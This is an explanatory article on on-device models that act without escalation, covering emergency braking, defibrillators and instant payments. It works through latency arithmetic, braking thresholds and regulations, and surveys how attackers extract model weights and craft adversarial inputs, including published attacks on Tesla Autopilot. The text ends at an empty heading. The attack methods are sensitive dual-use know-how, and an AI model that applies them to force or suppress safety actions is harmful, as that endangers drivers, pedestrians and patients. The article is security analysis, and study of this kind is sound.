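# On-device models that must act before anyone can check them: emergency braking, implanted devices and payment blocking

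## Why some decisions cannot wait for a server or a person

An on-device model is a trained model that is stored and runs on the equipment that uses it, such as a car, an implant or a phone. The usual alternative is to send the input to a server and wait for the answer. A local model answers at once and works without a network, which matters most for a few safety functions that have to act on the output of whatever model is running at that moment. But it also puts a copy of the model within reach of anyone who buys the product. Danda, Yuan and Chen (2021), in *Towards Stealing Deep Neural Networks on Mobile Devices*, copied neural networks with high accuracy just by interacting with the phone apps that contained them. Someone with such a copy can take their time developing a crafted input, which is one designed to make the model give the output an attacker wants.

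Automatic emergency braking (AEB) detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes itself. A car with AEB might be travelling at 80 km/h when its camera picks up a shape in the lane ahead, and its model estimates the probability that the shape is a pedestrian. Braking hard for a shadow would be a false action, meaning that the system acted when it should not have. It would be a missed action if the shape were a pedestrian and the car drove on. A system doing slower work can escalate a doubtful case, which means passing the decision to a server, a larger model or a person before acting. Emergency braking cannot wait for that. Neither can implanted defibrillators or instant payments, though the reasons differ and some are stronger than others.

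### How much time there is

At 80 km/h a car covers 22.2 metres a second, so it travels 4.4 m during a network round trip of 200 milliseconds (ms). *Engineering and Technical Concepts*, a chapter of guidance from the US Federal Highway Administration, puts emergency braking at 0.7 g or better for most vehicles. At 0.7 g, the car needs about 36 m to stop. If it would stop just short of a pedestrian by braking at once, then braking 200 ms late means it hits the pedestrian at 28 km/h. The speed at impact is √(2avt), where a is the deceleration, v the initial speed and t the delay. Because this speed grows with the square root of the delay, the first tenths of a second add more to it than later ones.

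Drivers respond far more slowly than networks. American road designers allow 2.5 seconds for a driver to react. The National Academies' *Sight Distance* (2025) defines this time as running from when the hazard becomes visible to when the driver starts the manoeuvre, for example by first touching the brake pedal. The car travels about 56 m in that time, well past the pedestrian. The figure is deliberately cautious. FHWA places it beyond the 90th percentile of drivers and gives 1.1 seconds for the mean driver, who would still reach the pedestrian at 66 km/h.

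A 200 ms round trip is unusually slow. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), a command sent to a remotely driven car and echoed back took 47 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 10 ms. The problem is the small share of round trips that take much longer. *TARMM* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports delays on a five-cell 5G network inside a university building, where most packets made the round trip in 15 to 40 ms. When the phone was moving, the 99th-percentile round trip rose from 40 to 124 ms. When someone walked with the phone from one cell to the next, data queued for more than 200 ms, and in one such handover the round trip exceeded 1.5 seconds and the phone lost packets. The network was lightly loaded throughout. Cars also change cells, but the exact figures do not carry over to a road because these tests were done indoors and on foot.

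| Delay before the brakes come on | Distance covered at 80 km/h | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 47 ms (average 5G round trip to a car) | 1.0 m | 14 km/h |
| 200 ms (slow round trip) | 4.4 m | 28 km/h |
| 1.1 s (mean driver) | 24 m | 66 km/h |
| 1.5 s (spike at a 5G handover) | 33 m | 77 km/h |
| 2.5 s (driver assumed in road design) | 56 m | 80 km/h |

In *Can the Cloud Drive?*, Parsa, Han and Choi (2026) modelled cloud-controlled driving in New York City and allowed the server at most one late answer in 100,000. At ten decisions a second, that still permits one late answer in just under three hours of driving. They allowed 100 ms for the whole loop from sensor to actuator when the server steers the car directly, and 300 ms only if the car keeps its own controller for immediate reactions.

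A server can sometimes meet the deadline. For a compact driving model, about 283 of the 432 combinations of network, fleet and workload that Parsa and colleagues tried were feasible within 100 ms in 2026. None were feasible for the large models that combine vision, language and action. The fixed steps alone took 132 to 164 ms on 2025 hardware, before any network delay, and the team expects them to drop below 100 ms only around 2027, or sooner with more compact number formats. So for now the deadline rules out the models most worth escalating to, though better hardware may let servers run them in time.

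An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) has more time to act. It detects dangerous heart rhythms and stops them with fast pacing or a shock. The most urgent is ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping. According to the MSD Manuals, a medical reference, it causes unconsciousness within seconds and irreversible brain damage after about five minutes. *Timing of Circulatory and Neurological Events in Syncope* (van Dijk, van Rossum and Thijs, 2020) puts the loss of consciousness at about 8 seconds after the last heartbeat. *Timing of syncope in ictal asystole as a guide* gives a range of 4 to 15 seconds and an average of 5 to 6. Both papers describe hearts that have stopped beating, but the timing should be similar in fibrillation because it also leaves the brain without blood.

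The implant uses several of those seconds to count beats. *A Cumulative Electrical Risk Score Is Associated with Appropriate ICD Therapy* describes one hospital's settings for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that is more organised than fibrillation. The device waits for 30 fast beats out of 40, about 9 seconds, before it treats tachycardia, and the count for fibrillation is shorter. A 200 ms round trip to a server would add little to waits of this length. The deadline is too short for a cardiologist to receive and read a tracing, but it does not by itself rule out a remote computer.

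Instant payments also leave too little time for a person to check them. European rules allow ten seconds for a transfer in euros, which is enough for fifty round trips of 200 ms but not for a phone call to the customer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) records that when banks screened each instant transfer against sanctions lists, staff could not check the flagged transfers in time. The banks therefore rejected them all, although the large majority of flagged transfers turn out on inspection to be innocent.

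### Connection, energy and absence

Apart from the deadline, there are three reasons for not escalating a decision to a server or a person. The most obvious is that there may be no connection, which happens in tunnels and remote areas and can also happen in a crowded city. In the New York model, with vehicles in use 45% of the time, a 5G network could support self-driving cars that upload raw sensor data only if they made up no more than about 2% of the city's vehicles. The limit was about 9% if the cars sent compressed features instead.

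An attacker can also jam a radio link. An attacker could easily disable a brake that needed a server's approval this way, or trigger one that braked whenever the server stopped replying. A system that refers decisions to a server or a person therefore still needs the on-device model to decide when no reply comes, and an attacker who can cut the link can force the system to rely on that decision.

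Radio also drains an implant's battery. *Continuous Monitoring in Implantable Cardiac Devices* reports that remote monitoring shortens the battery life of one manufacturer's pacemakers by 1 to 1.5 years, at only one or two transmissions a day. It also reports that a pacemaker uses 33.5 microjoules per heartbeat, or about 3.4 joules a day at 70 beats a minute. *On-Device Inference versus Wireless Streaming* (2025) measured a heart patch worn on the skin and found that streaming its signal over Bluetooth took 13 to 31 times the power of running a neural network on the patch, an estimated 99 to 228 joules a day against 7.4. One day of that streaming would use as much energy as the pacemaker uses in one to two months. A patch is not an implant, and the choice of radio makes a large difference, though not enough to close the gap. *Cardiac implantable electronic devices' longevity* found that remote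 monitoring over older radio links drew three times the power of Bluetooth.

Limited battery energy is a much weaker argument against an occasional transmission, though, than against streaming everything. *A Capsule-Sized Multi-Wavelength Wireless Optical System for Edge-AI-Based Classification of Gastrointestinal Bleeding* (2026) describes a bleeding sensor built to fit in a capsule. The sensor used 51 microampere-hours of battery charge to transmit raw data ten times, but only 6 to classify data locally nine times and then transmit once. An ICD that transmitted only when it suspected fibrillation would probably have enough charge to do so, but it would still need a phone or bedside unit in range to relay the message and someone at the other end to answer.

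Often nobody is available to check the decision. When a heart stops, the patient is the only person certain to be present, and cannot help. Van Dijk and colleagues describe how people in this state typically notice nothing for the first 3 or 4 seconds and lose consciousness a few seconds later. Many will already have been asleep. A car's driver is present but may not be looking at the road, which is much of the reason for fitting automatic emergency braking. Instant transfers run around the clock, so even a bank willing to delay some of them would need reviewers working all night.

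Of the three, only emergency braking uses a trained model that runs on the device and acts without relying on a server or a person. Payment scoring also acts without human review, but it usually runs on the bank's own servers, so an attacker does not get a copy of the model by buying a phone.

ICDs must act without a server or a person, but most do not use a trained model to decide on a shock. *Understanding Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Electrophysiologist* (Ramanathan and Trayanova, 2026) describes their rhythm detection as hierarchical rule-based logic, with criteria that experts wrote in advance. The rules can fail in cases they did not anticipate, such as atrial fibrillation that drives the ventricles fast, and patients then receive unnecessary treatment. Machine learning has entered this field mostly where there is time to escalate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of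 Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Antoun, Alkhayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews systems that filter false alerts and sort remote transmissions so that clinicians read only the worrying ones. *A Large, Real‐World Cohort Analysis of Arrhythmia Detection and Therapeutic Interventions* followed patients with implanted monitors that record but do not treat, and the algorithms checked episodes after upload. ICDs are still relevant here because they have long acted alone on uncertain signals. They are also open to crafted inputs, since an attacker who knows the thresholds does not need to extract model weights.

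### Acting on a probability, and what an attacker changes

A system that cannot escalate has to act, or not, on its own estimate. Call p the probability that the danger is real, C_false the cost of a false action and C_missed the cost of a missed one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because it is a mistake only if the danger is not real. Holding back has an expected cost of p × C_missed. Acting is the cheaper choice when

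p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If a needless stop does 1 unit of harm and missing a pedestrian does 50, the car should brake whenever the probability that a pedestrian is there exceeds 1/51, or about 0.02. With a lorry close behind, a needless stop might do 10 units of harm, which would raise the threshold to 10/60, or about 0.17.

The rule is sound as long as p matches the actual frequency of danger, so that roughly three in ten outputs of 0.3 involve a real danger. This holds for the inputs that ordinary roads produce, but an attacker can choose other inputs. With an extracted model, a copy of the weights taken from the device or its software, the attacker can test images until the copy outputs 0.97 for an empty lane. If the image also works on the car, the car's model will output 0.97 when no pedestrian is there.

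A designer might try to fix the braking rule by allowing for attacks. If a share q of strong detections are fake, the chance that an output of 0.97 comes from a real pedestrian is 0.97 × (1 − q). If failing to brake for a pedestrian is 50 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should still brake unless q exceeds about 98%, so even a designer who expects most strong detections to be fake should leave the threshold alone. No one can estimate q from past driving, because the attacker sets it. The attacker also chooses when to strike and will prefer a moment when a lorry is behind the car, so C_false can no longer be treated as an average.

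An attacker may try to force an action, so that a car brakes for nothing, an implanted defibrillator shocks a healthy heart, or a bank blocks an honest shop's payments. An attacker may instead try to suppress an action, so that the car does not brake for a pedestrian, the defibrillator fails to shock a heart in fibrillation, or a fraudulent transfer goes through. A change that makes one kind of attack harder often makes the other easier.

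Many classifiers compute a score on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), before they turn it into a probability. On that scale, a braking threshold of 0.02 is about −3.9. An attacker has to raise the score by about 3 to force a stop on a road that the model scores at 0.001, but has to lower it by nearly 7 to hide a pedestrian that the model scores at 0.95. How hard each shift is depends on the model, but a low threshold, chosen because missing a pedestrian is so dangerous, reduces the shift needed to force a stop. Raising the threshold increases that shift but reduces the one needed to hide a pedestrian.

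A designer can still bound quantities that do not depend on p. Total harm from forced actions is at most the harm one action can do, times the number of actions a device will take, times the number of devices the attacker reaches. If a brake can slow the car only by a set amount, or an implant can deliver only a set number of shocks in a row, those limits hold whatever the model outputs.

Caps are less effective at limiting the harm from suppression. Capping the force or frequency of braking doesn't protect a pedestrian if the car fails to brake. A cap on frequency can even help an attacker, who may force enough unnecessary stops to use up the allowance before a real hazard appears. When an action is suppressed, the danger does the same harm it would have done without the system. That harm may be small in a car with an attentive driver, but a patient in fibrillation will die within minutes.

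## How an extracted model helps an attacker craft inputs

An attacker who wants to force or suppress an action needs an input that moves the model's output across the threshold for acting, and a copy of the model makes that input easier to find. The attacker first extracts the weights from a device and rebuilds the model in a form that shows how each part of an input affects the output. The attacker then searches for a change to the input that produces the wrong answer. The change must still work through a real camera or other sensor. If it does, it may work on every unit with the same weights.

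Most published measurements come from phone apps and cover only the search for an input that fools the model. There are fewer studies of cars, and they show how much work an attacker still has to do after finding such an input.

### Getting the weights out

Many app developers ship the model as an ordinary file inside the app. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, searched 62,583 apps and found 960 models in 568 of them. Many were copies, which left 245 distinct models. Developers had left 177 of these unprotected and encrypted or otherwise protected 60. The remaining 8 ran on vendors' private software, so the team could feed them inputs but not open them.

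Encryption gives limited protection, because the app has to decrypt the model in the phone's memory before running it. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extracted all 1,345 unencrypted models from 403 apps, and 19 of the 21 encrypted ones. An earlier tool recovered only 7 of the 21. The THEMIS tool is meant to protect models by writing a watermark into their weights. The watermark is a hidden response to a secret pattern, which the owner can later use to prove that a rival is using a stolen copy. Watermarking worked in 327 of the 403 apps. It does not stop anyone from studying the copy, and the team acknowledges that someone could misuse the tool to plant their own hidden response.

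An attacker who cannot read the model file can try to infer the weights from the chip's power consumption. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated this attack with noise-free measurements. They needed 5,000 measurements to copy an eight-layer network well enough to match its accuracy, but 200,000 were not enough for a 21-layer network. With realistic noise, even the first layer took more than ten million measurements. Recovering the exact weights of a full network this way is still an open problem.

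An attacker does not need the exact weights, however. In the same simulation, crafted images built on an approximate copy of the eight-layer network fooled the original about as often as images built on a perfect copy, and more often than images built on a separate network trained for the same task. A defence that only keeps the last few digits of each weight secret would therefore give little protection.

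### Searching with gradients

The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

maximise J(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, such as a camera image, y is the correct answer for it, and θ stands for the model's weights. J is the loss, which grows as the model's answer moves away from y. δ is the change to x, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is the largest size the attacker will accept, often too small for a person to notice.

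To cause a missed action, the attacker might start with an image x of a pedestrian and its correct label y, "pedestrian". A high J then means the model no longer detects the pedestrian. To cause a false action, the attacker starts with an image of an empty road, sets the wrong label y′ to "pedestrian", and minimizes J(θ, x + δ, y′) instead.

The search is fast for anyone who has θ. One calculation gives the gradient of J, which shows for every pixel whether making it brighter or darker would raise J, and by how much. The attacker changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises J, recalculates the gradient and repeats. Researchers call this a white-box attack.

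In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the model's weights. They can try inputs on the real system and watch what it does, or search for inputs that work on a substitute model and hope they carry over. Estimating the gradient for an image of 1.2 million pixels by changing one pixel at a time would take 1.2 million trials. Better methods need far fewer, but every trial still takes time on the real device.

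### What the phone-app studies found

Attackers usually cannot get gradients from the models in phone apps as shipped, because developers convert them to a compact format that only runs forwards, from input to answer. The first attacks used public models instead.

Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, extracted 267 models from 62,822 Android apps. Of these, 182 came unchanged from a Google vision toolkit, and about half of the rest closely resembled models that anyone could download. Developers often start from a public model and retrain only part of it, which is called fine-tuning. For each of ten fine-tuned models, all from different apps, the researchers used the public model it was based on to craft images, then tried those images on the app's version.

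All ten models misclassified some of the images, so the paper reports ten successes out of ten. The average success rate per model was 23%, compared with 7% when the researchers used a random public model in place of the parent. The attack succeeded in 57% of attempts against a skin-cancer model that was almost identical to its parent, and in 7% against a map app's road-condition model. These figures are rough because each model was tested on only ten images. *Smart App Attack* (Huang and Chen, 2022) refined the method and succeeded against 38 of 53 apps.

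Deng and colleagues set a stricter standard, counting a model as defeated only if an attack fooled it on at least 80% of the test images. Standard attack software could directly defeat only 16 of their 245 models, or 6.53%, mainly because a model file does not show how the app processes an image before the model receives it, or what each output means. The team wrote a tool that recovers this information from the phone app's code, which let them defeat 116 models, or 47.35%.

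In the same study, the team defeated 103 of the 204 models that it could run outside their apps (white-box attacks) and 13 of the 41 that it could only query (black-box attacks). A white-box attack took 9.6 minutes per model on average, including the analysis of the app, and a black-box attack took 69 minutes. The two groups contained different models, so the difference in access may not fully explain the gap in success.

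In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) removed the need for a public parent model by building a tool that converts compact phone models back into a form that lets an attacker compute gradients. The tool worked on 226 of the 244 models they had taken from apps, while existing converters worked on 16. The 18 models on which the tool failed all contained operations that it could not match to standard ones.

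They then attacked nine image classifiers, first using the rebuilt weights and later using look-alike models they made by retraining public ones. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of images that fooled a classifier.

| Size of the change to the image | With rebuilt weights | With a look-alike model |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest tested | 0.6–90% | 0–5% |
| Ten times larger | 15–96% | 0.2–20% |
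| A hundred times larger | 96–100% | 2–41% |

The paper's best-known result, a rise from 10.23% to 89.03%, comes from one general-purpose classifier and compares the largest change made without the weights to the smallest change made with them. That smallest change fooled a sign-language classifier on fewer than 1% of images. The bottom row is more informative because it compares changes of the same size, and attackers with the weights do better against every classifier.

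Forcing one particular wrong answer was harder. At the largest size, attacks built with the rebuilt weights produced the chosen answer on 72% to nearly 100% of images, while those built with the look-alike models did so on at most 11%. In a car, almost any wrong answer can hide a pedestrian, but making the car brake for nothing requires a specific one, so an attacker without the weights may find it easier to hide a pedestrian than to force a stop. However, the low threshold for braking makes a stop easier to force.

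All of these attacks relied on supplying digital images, but a phone's owner normally decides what to photograph. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on phone models, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) treat control over the victim's input as a strong and often impractical assumption, and conclude that "local model exposure does not directly translate into system-level exploitability". Apps that verify their user's identity are an exception, because the attacker may be the person holding the phone. Deng and colleagues found 23 face-recognition models and 14 that read identity cards. A car is also more exposed than a phone, because its camera records whatever is on the road, including things a stranger has put there.

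### Making the input work on a road

An attacker who supplies an image file can set every pixel. On a road, the attacker can change only part of the scene, for example with a sticker or a screen, and the camera then sees it from changing distances and angles and in different light. The search has to allow for this, so the objective becomes

maximise the average over t of J(θ, t(x, δ), y)

where δ is now the pattern on the sticker and t is one way the scene might reach the camera. A pattern that works for one t may fail for the next, and the best average is usually lower than the best result for a single image. *The Outline of Deception*, a study of stickers on traffic signs, reports that physical attacks typically need much larger changes than digital ones (*The Outline of Deception*, 2025).

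An attacker who has the weights can run the model on a desktop computer, simulate thousands of views and calculate the gradient for each one. Without the weights, the attacker has to test on a real car or rely on a substitute model.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) gives an idea of how well substitute models work. It took sign attacks from academic research and tested them on commercial cars, without access to the cars' weights. The attacks succeeded 51.6% of the time on academic models and 6.67% of the time on the cars. The 6.67% is an average, and the attacks fooled at least one car's sign-reading function every time.

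The gap between 51.6% and 6.67% has at least two possible causes. The cars' models may differ too much from the substitutes, in which case an extracted model would close much of the gap. The cars may also process sensor input in ways that weaken the attack, which an attacker could not overcome with the weights alone. The averages do not show how much each cause contributes.

### Two teams inside Tesla's Autopilot computer

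*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (Tencent Keen Security Lab, 2019) describes how researchers gained full access to the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in a Model S. They attacked two functions that relied on cameras alone. One estimated the probability of rain and switched on the wipers, and the other found lane markings.

Even with full access, the researchers could not get gradients, because Tesla had converted the network's calculations to 8-bit integers and compiled some layers in a private format. They treated the network as a black box, feeding images to the car's own computer and reading the resulting scores, which took at least a second per image. At that rate, estimating the gradient pixel by pixel for one image of 1.2 million pixels would take two weeks. The team instead used a search method that needs no gradients and raised one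 image's rain score from 0.01 to 0.82, with hardly any visible difference.

That image existed only as a file, so to attack a real camera, the researchers placed a television in front of the car and used the search to find patterns for the screen, based on how the car responded. One pattern had the same effect as sprinkling water on the windscreen. They developed the attacks using their access to one car, but a target car would not need to be hacked first.

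The lane attacks showed that it was easier to make the car detect a false lane marking than to hide a real one. The researchers could hide a marking only with patches so conspicuous that they thought the driver would be alerted. A few small stickers at a junction were enough to create a false marking, which could lead a car that was steering itself into the oncoming lane. The researchers suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken or partly covered markings. Such training would make a lane hard to hide, and might also make the network more likely to detect one from a few marks on the ground. This result comes from one car with 2018 software, but it fits the general pattern that making a system's response harder to suppress also makes it easier to force.

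Tencent Keen Security Lab also published Tesla's replies. Tesla said of the wipers that drivers would not face a television directly in front of the windscreen, and that this is not a safety issue. It said of the lanes that a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be prepared to do so. The first reply is reasonable, although the researchers suggested that a roadside screen or an advertising display on the back of a taxi might work instead. The second holds only if the driver has enough time to notice and react, which cannot be assumed in emergency braking.

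The researchers also steered the car with a gamepad by breaking into the computer's software and sending false steering commands. This is the closest any of this work comes to controlling the device, but it required no crafted input and no knowledge of the weights. Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability in 2017 and released another security update in 2018.

In December 2023, a team from the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) presented a different method of breaking into Tesla's Autopilot computer. According to Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), the summary of their talk, they gained full control of the computer by disturbing its supply voltage and could then extract arbitrary code and user data. One aim was to give outsiders access to camera recordings and sensor data that might help crash investigators. The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot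 mode* puts the cost at a few hundred euros for tools, plus a circuit board from a scrap dealer.

Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues explain in *Glitching AP4*, later slides on a newer version of the computer, that Tesla encrypts the weights and that the decrypted weights never leave the neural processor's secure memory. But they list the encryption key among the things that someone can extract, and they warn that the method threatens the weights in particular. They mention that outsiders could now study crafted inputs, but they don't demonstrate any. Their method requires physical access to the circuit board, so it gives no direct control over anyone else's car, but it could provide a model that other cars also run.

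The private format that stopped the Keen researchers from calculating gradients may be a weaker barrier now. *NeuroDeX* (2025) presents a tool for recovering neural networks from compiled programs. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe another, REDLC, that uses machine learning to turn compiled code back into a model that can be retrained. Such tools automate work that engineers otherwise do by hand, so they should make reverse engineering easier, but it is unclear how much they would help with a car's firmware.

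### From known weights to a controlled device

None of these teams used extracted weights to make a car brake needlessly or fail to brake for a pedestrian. An attacker who has the weights still faces several obstacles, which differ from one device to another.

An attacker who has crafted an input must still get it to the model, and how hard that is depends on the system. For emergency braking, anyone can put an object beside a road. Someone attacking an implanted defibrillator would have to alter the electrical signal it senses inside the body, which is much harder. A fraudster fills in the details of a transfer and so controls much of the input, but usually has no copy of the bank's model.

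A car also combines many images before it acts. Suppose its camera takes 30 images a second and the software requires ten detections in a row. The crafted pattern then has to work while the car travels about 7 m at 80 km/h. If the pattern had an independent 90% chance of working on each image, it would work on all ten about 35% of the time. With a 50% chance, it would do so about once in a thousand attempts. Consecutive images resemble each other, so the true chance of working on all ten is probably higher. Requiring ten detections in a row also makes it easier to hide a pedestrian, because the attacker needs to cause only one missed detection in every ten images.

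Other sensors and fixed rules may also block the attack. A pattern made to fool a camera does not affect a radar, for example. But an attacker who has extracted the firmware can read the thresholds and rules along with the weights, and can plan around them. Rules that depend on secrecy then give no protection, though a cap on braking force still works after the attacker has read it.

Keeping the weights secret would not end the threat either. Anyone who buys the car can test inputs on it for as long as they like, which is essentially what the Keen researchers did. Having the weights mainly makes the search for a working input faster and more reliable. Some attacks, such as feeding a false signal to a sensor, need no model at all.

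Extraction is a concern largely because an attacker can spend weeks on one copy of a model and use the result on every identical copy. *Mind Your Boundaries* (2026) reports that app developers usually send every user the same package, with the same weights. An input sent over a network could reach far more devices in the same time than a sticker on a road, which works only on passing cars that run a similar enough model.

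## How emergency braking decides, and how its braking is limited

After a car's model reports an object, several steps of simple arithmetic with fixed thresholds determine how the car responds. They set how long a false detection has to last before the car brakes, how far away it starts to brake and how hard it brakes. A pattern on the roadside can stop the car, or keep it from stopping, only by changing the result of these steps, so they also determine much of the harm that a fooled model can do.

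### From a detection to the brakes

An AEB system first detects a shape ahead with a camera, a radar or both, and a model classifies it as a vehicle, a pedestrian or something harmless. Tracking software then matches detections from one image to the next to work out each object's position and speed, and discards shapes that appear only once. This filters out brief errors but takes time. In the earlier example of ten images in a row, it took a third of a second.

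The software then calculates the time to collision, which is the distance to the object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car doing 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) that is 50 m behind a stopped lorry has 2.3 seconds. If the lorry is moving at 60 km/h, the same 50 m gives 9 seconds, and the car doesn't need to brake yet. An attacker can therefore force a stop by making a real lorry seem closer or slower than it is, or prevent one by making it seem further away, without having to invent or hide an object.

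*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) rule that made these systems compulsory, describes how they respond as a crash approaches. The car warns the driver with a sound and a light. If the driver does nothing, the car applies the brakes. If the driver brakes too gently to avoid the crash, the car adds braking force.

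A driver can usually cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator firmly, but if the car brakes by mistake, the driver must first realise that the road is clear. If that takes 1.1 seconds, the average time drivers need to brake for a hazard, a car braking at 0.7 g will already have slowed from 80 to 53 km/h.

### The thresholds at 80 km/h

Manufacturers choose their own thresholds, but researchers have published a set. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated a car running OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program that anyone can download, and gave it an emergency brake based on published guidelines. Their system warns the driver when the time to collision falls below

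2.5 s + V / a_driver

where V is the car's speed, 2.5 seconds is the allowance for the driver to react, and a_driver is how hard the driver is assumed to brake. It then brakes at 90%, 95% and 100% of full force as the time to collision falls below V/3.8, V/5.8 and V/9.8. The table works these out for a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 22.2 m/s, with a driver who brakes at 0.4 g.

| Stage | Time to collision | Distance to the stopped vehicle |
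|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8.2 s | 181 m |
| 90% braking (V/3.8) | 5.8 s | 130 m |
| 95% braking (V/5.8) | 3.8 s | 85 m |
| Full braking (V/9.8) | 2.3 s | 50 m |

The numbers 3.8, 5.8 and 9.8 are decelerations in metres per second squared, and 9.8 is 1 g, about the most that good tyres can achieve on a dry road. V/9.8 is therefore the time the car would take to stop at 1 g. Its average speed while stopping is half its original speed, so it travels V²/(2 × 9.8), or 25 m. The time to collision is calculated as if the car kept going at full speed, and in that time it would travel V²/9.8, or 50 m. Full braking therefore starts at twice the ideal stopping distance, whatever the speed.

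The spare 25 m allows for the time the brakes take to build up pressure, and it lets the car stop on a road where the tyres can manage only 0.5 g. At 0.7 g the car needs 36 m to stop, which leaves 14 m for a late detection, or about 0.6 seconds at 80 km/h.

The earlier stages guard against false stops much less than the word "staged" suggests. Braking at 90% of full force is already an emergency stop, and a car that started it at 130 m and kept the brakes on would stop about 100 m short of the other vehicle. V/3.8 is therefore the threshold that matters for needless stops in this design, because the car is already braking hard by the time it reaches the other two.

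### What an earlier trigger costs

A car that brakes from further away has more room to recover from a late or uncertain detection, so it hits fewer things. But it has to decide on worse evidence, because an object at 130 m covers about a seventh as many pixels in the camera image as it does at 50 m. It will also sometimes brake for people it was never going to hit, because they have more time to avoid the danger. Someone walking at 5 km/h covers about 3 m in 2.3 seconds but 8 m in 5.8 seconds, which is enough to reach the kerb and stop, or to clear the lane.

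The timing also determines how long an attacker who wants the car to hit a stopped vehicle has to keep that vehicle hidden from the car. At 0.7 g, the car can still stop if it brakes at least 36 m away. If it would normally first brake at 50 m, the attacker has to hide the vehicle for about 0.6 seconds, until the car reaches 36 m. If it would first brake at 130 m, the attacker has to hide the vehicle for 4.2 seconds, while its image grows and the viewing angle changes.

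An earlier trigger mostly protects against suppression, but it makes forcing a stop easier. The attacker needs a false object to last only long enough for the tracking software to accept it, and an earlier trigger gives 130 m of road in which this can happen, rather than 50 m. A pattern seen from that far away covers fewer pixels, which offsets some of the attacker's advantage, but moving the trigger later still mostly protects against forced stops.

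### What the US standard requires

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) sets minimum requirements for automatic emergency braking. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* applies to new cars and light trucks of up to 4,536 kg, and most manufacturers must comply from 1 September 2029. Braking for vehicles ahead must work at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h, and braking for pedestrians at any speed between 10 and 73 km/h.

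On the test track, the car must not touch the target at all. The table lists the tests.

| Target | Speed of the car under test |
|---|---|
| Stopped car | 10–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes |
| Car 12–40 m ahead that brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h |
| Adult crossing the road | 10–60 km/h |
| Child walking out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h |
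| Adult standing in the car's path | 10–55 km/h |
| Adult walking along the car's path | 10–65 km/h |

Several of the adult tests take place in the dark as well as in daylight.

The test with the child leaves the least time to decide. The child walks at 5 km/h and comes into view about 2.2 m from the middle of the car's path, so it gets there in about 1.6 seconds. To stop in time from 50 km/h at 0.7 g, the car has to start braking about 1 second before it would reach the child. That leaves roughly 0.6 seconds to detect the child, track it, decide and build up brake pressure. A system that waits a third of a second for ten matching images uses more than half of that time.

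FMVSS 127 also includes two tests for false braking, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches, which is safe to cross but reflects radar strongly. In the other, it drives between two stationary cars 4.5 m apart. The car passes if its automatic braking adds less than 0.25 g of deceleration to any braking by the driver. At 0.25 g a car loses about 9 km/h each second, so brief, mild automatic braking would pass.

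The 0.25 g limit applies only to these two tests, not to braking on the road. A car that could never brake harder than 0.25 g would need 101 m to stop from 80 km/h and 39 m from 50 km/h, but in the child test the car is only about 22 m away when the child appears. To pass that test, an emergency braking system must be able to brake hard on short notice, and an attacker who forces a stop can make the car brake just as hard.

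The speed range does not work as a cap either, because the standard requires braking for vehicles at speeds up to 145 km/h. If a manufacturer switched off pedestrian braking above 73 km/h so that a fake pedestrian could not stop a car on a motorway, the attacker would use a fake vehicle instead.

None of these tests uses an object designed to fool the car. The steel plate and the gap between the parked cars are known sources of error, so a manufacturer can train and tune a system until it handles both, but it has not seen a pattern crafted by an attacker. Test conditions are also simpler than those on most roads. The standard rules out rain, fog, low sun ahead and overhead structures such as bridges and sign gantries, and allows no other objects within 7.4 m of the car's path.

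The remaining requirements mainly concern suppression. The car must continuously check itself for malfunctions, including a blocked sensor, and light a warning if its braking no longer meets the standard. This check should detect a covered camera, but probably not a pattern that misleads the model without blocking the camera. Even when the warning works, it only prompts the driver to take more care.

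The standard allows almost no off switches. Police vehicles may have one, and the braking may switch off in tow mode, in low-range four-wheel drive or while another system that would interfere with it is on. Otherwise it stays on, and in nearly all cases the car must restore it each time the driver starts the engine or motor. Someone with a few minutes inside the car therefore can't use an ordinary control to leave it without emergency braking. But owners who hear of a pattern that stops their model of car also can't turn the function off while they wait for a repair.

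UN Regulation 152, which the European Union and many other countries apply to cars and light vans, demands less than the US standard. As it came into force in 2020, it required braking for other vehicles at speeds between 10 and 60 km/h and for pedestrians between 20 and 60 km/h, and it allowed some impacts near the top of those ranges. Manufacturers must let the driver interrupt the braking, and they may include an off switch if the system comes back on at the next start. They must also avoid braking when no collision is imminent, but neither the UN rule nor the US standard includes a test with crafted inputs. A car built only to the UN rule can start braking later, which should mean fewer false stops on ordinary roads and somewhat less protection for whoever is in front.

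### Whether braking is the conservative action

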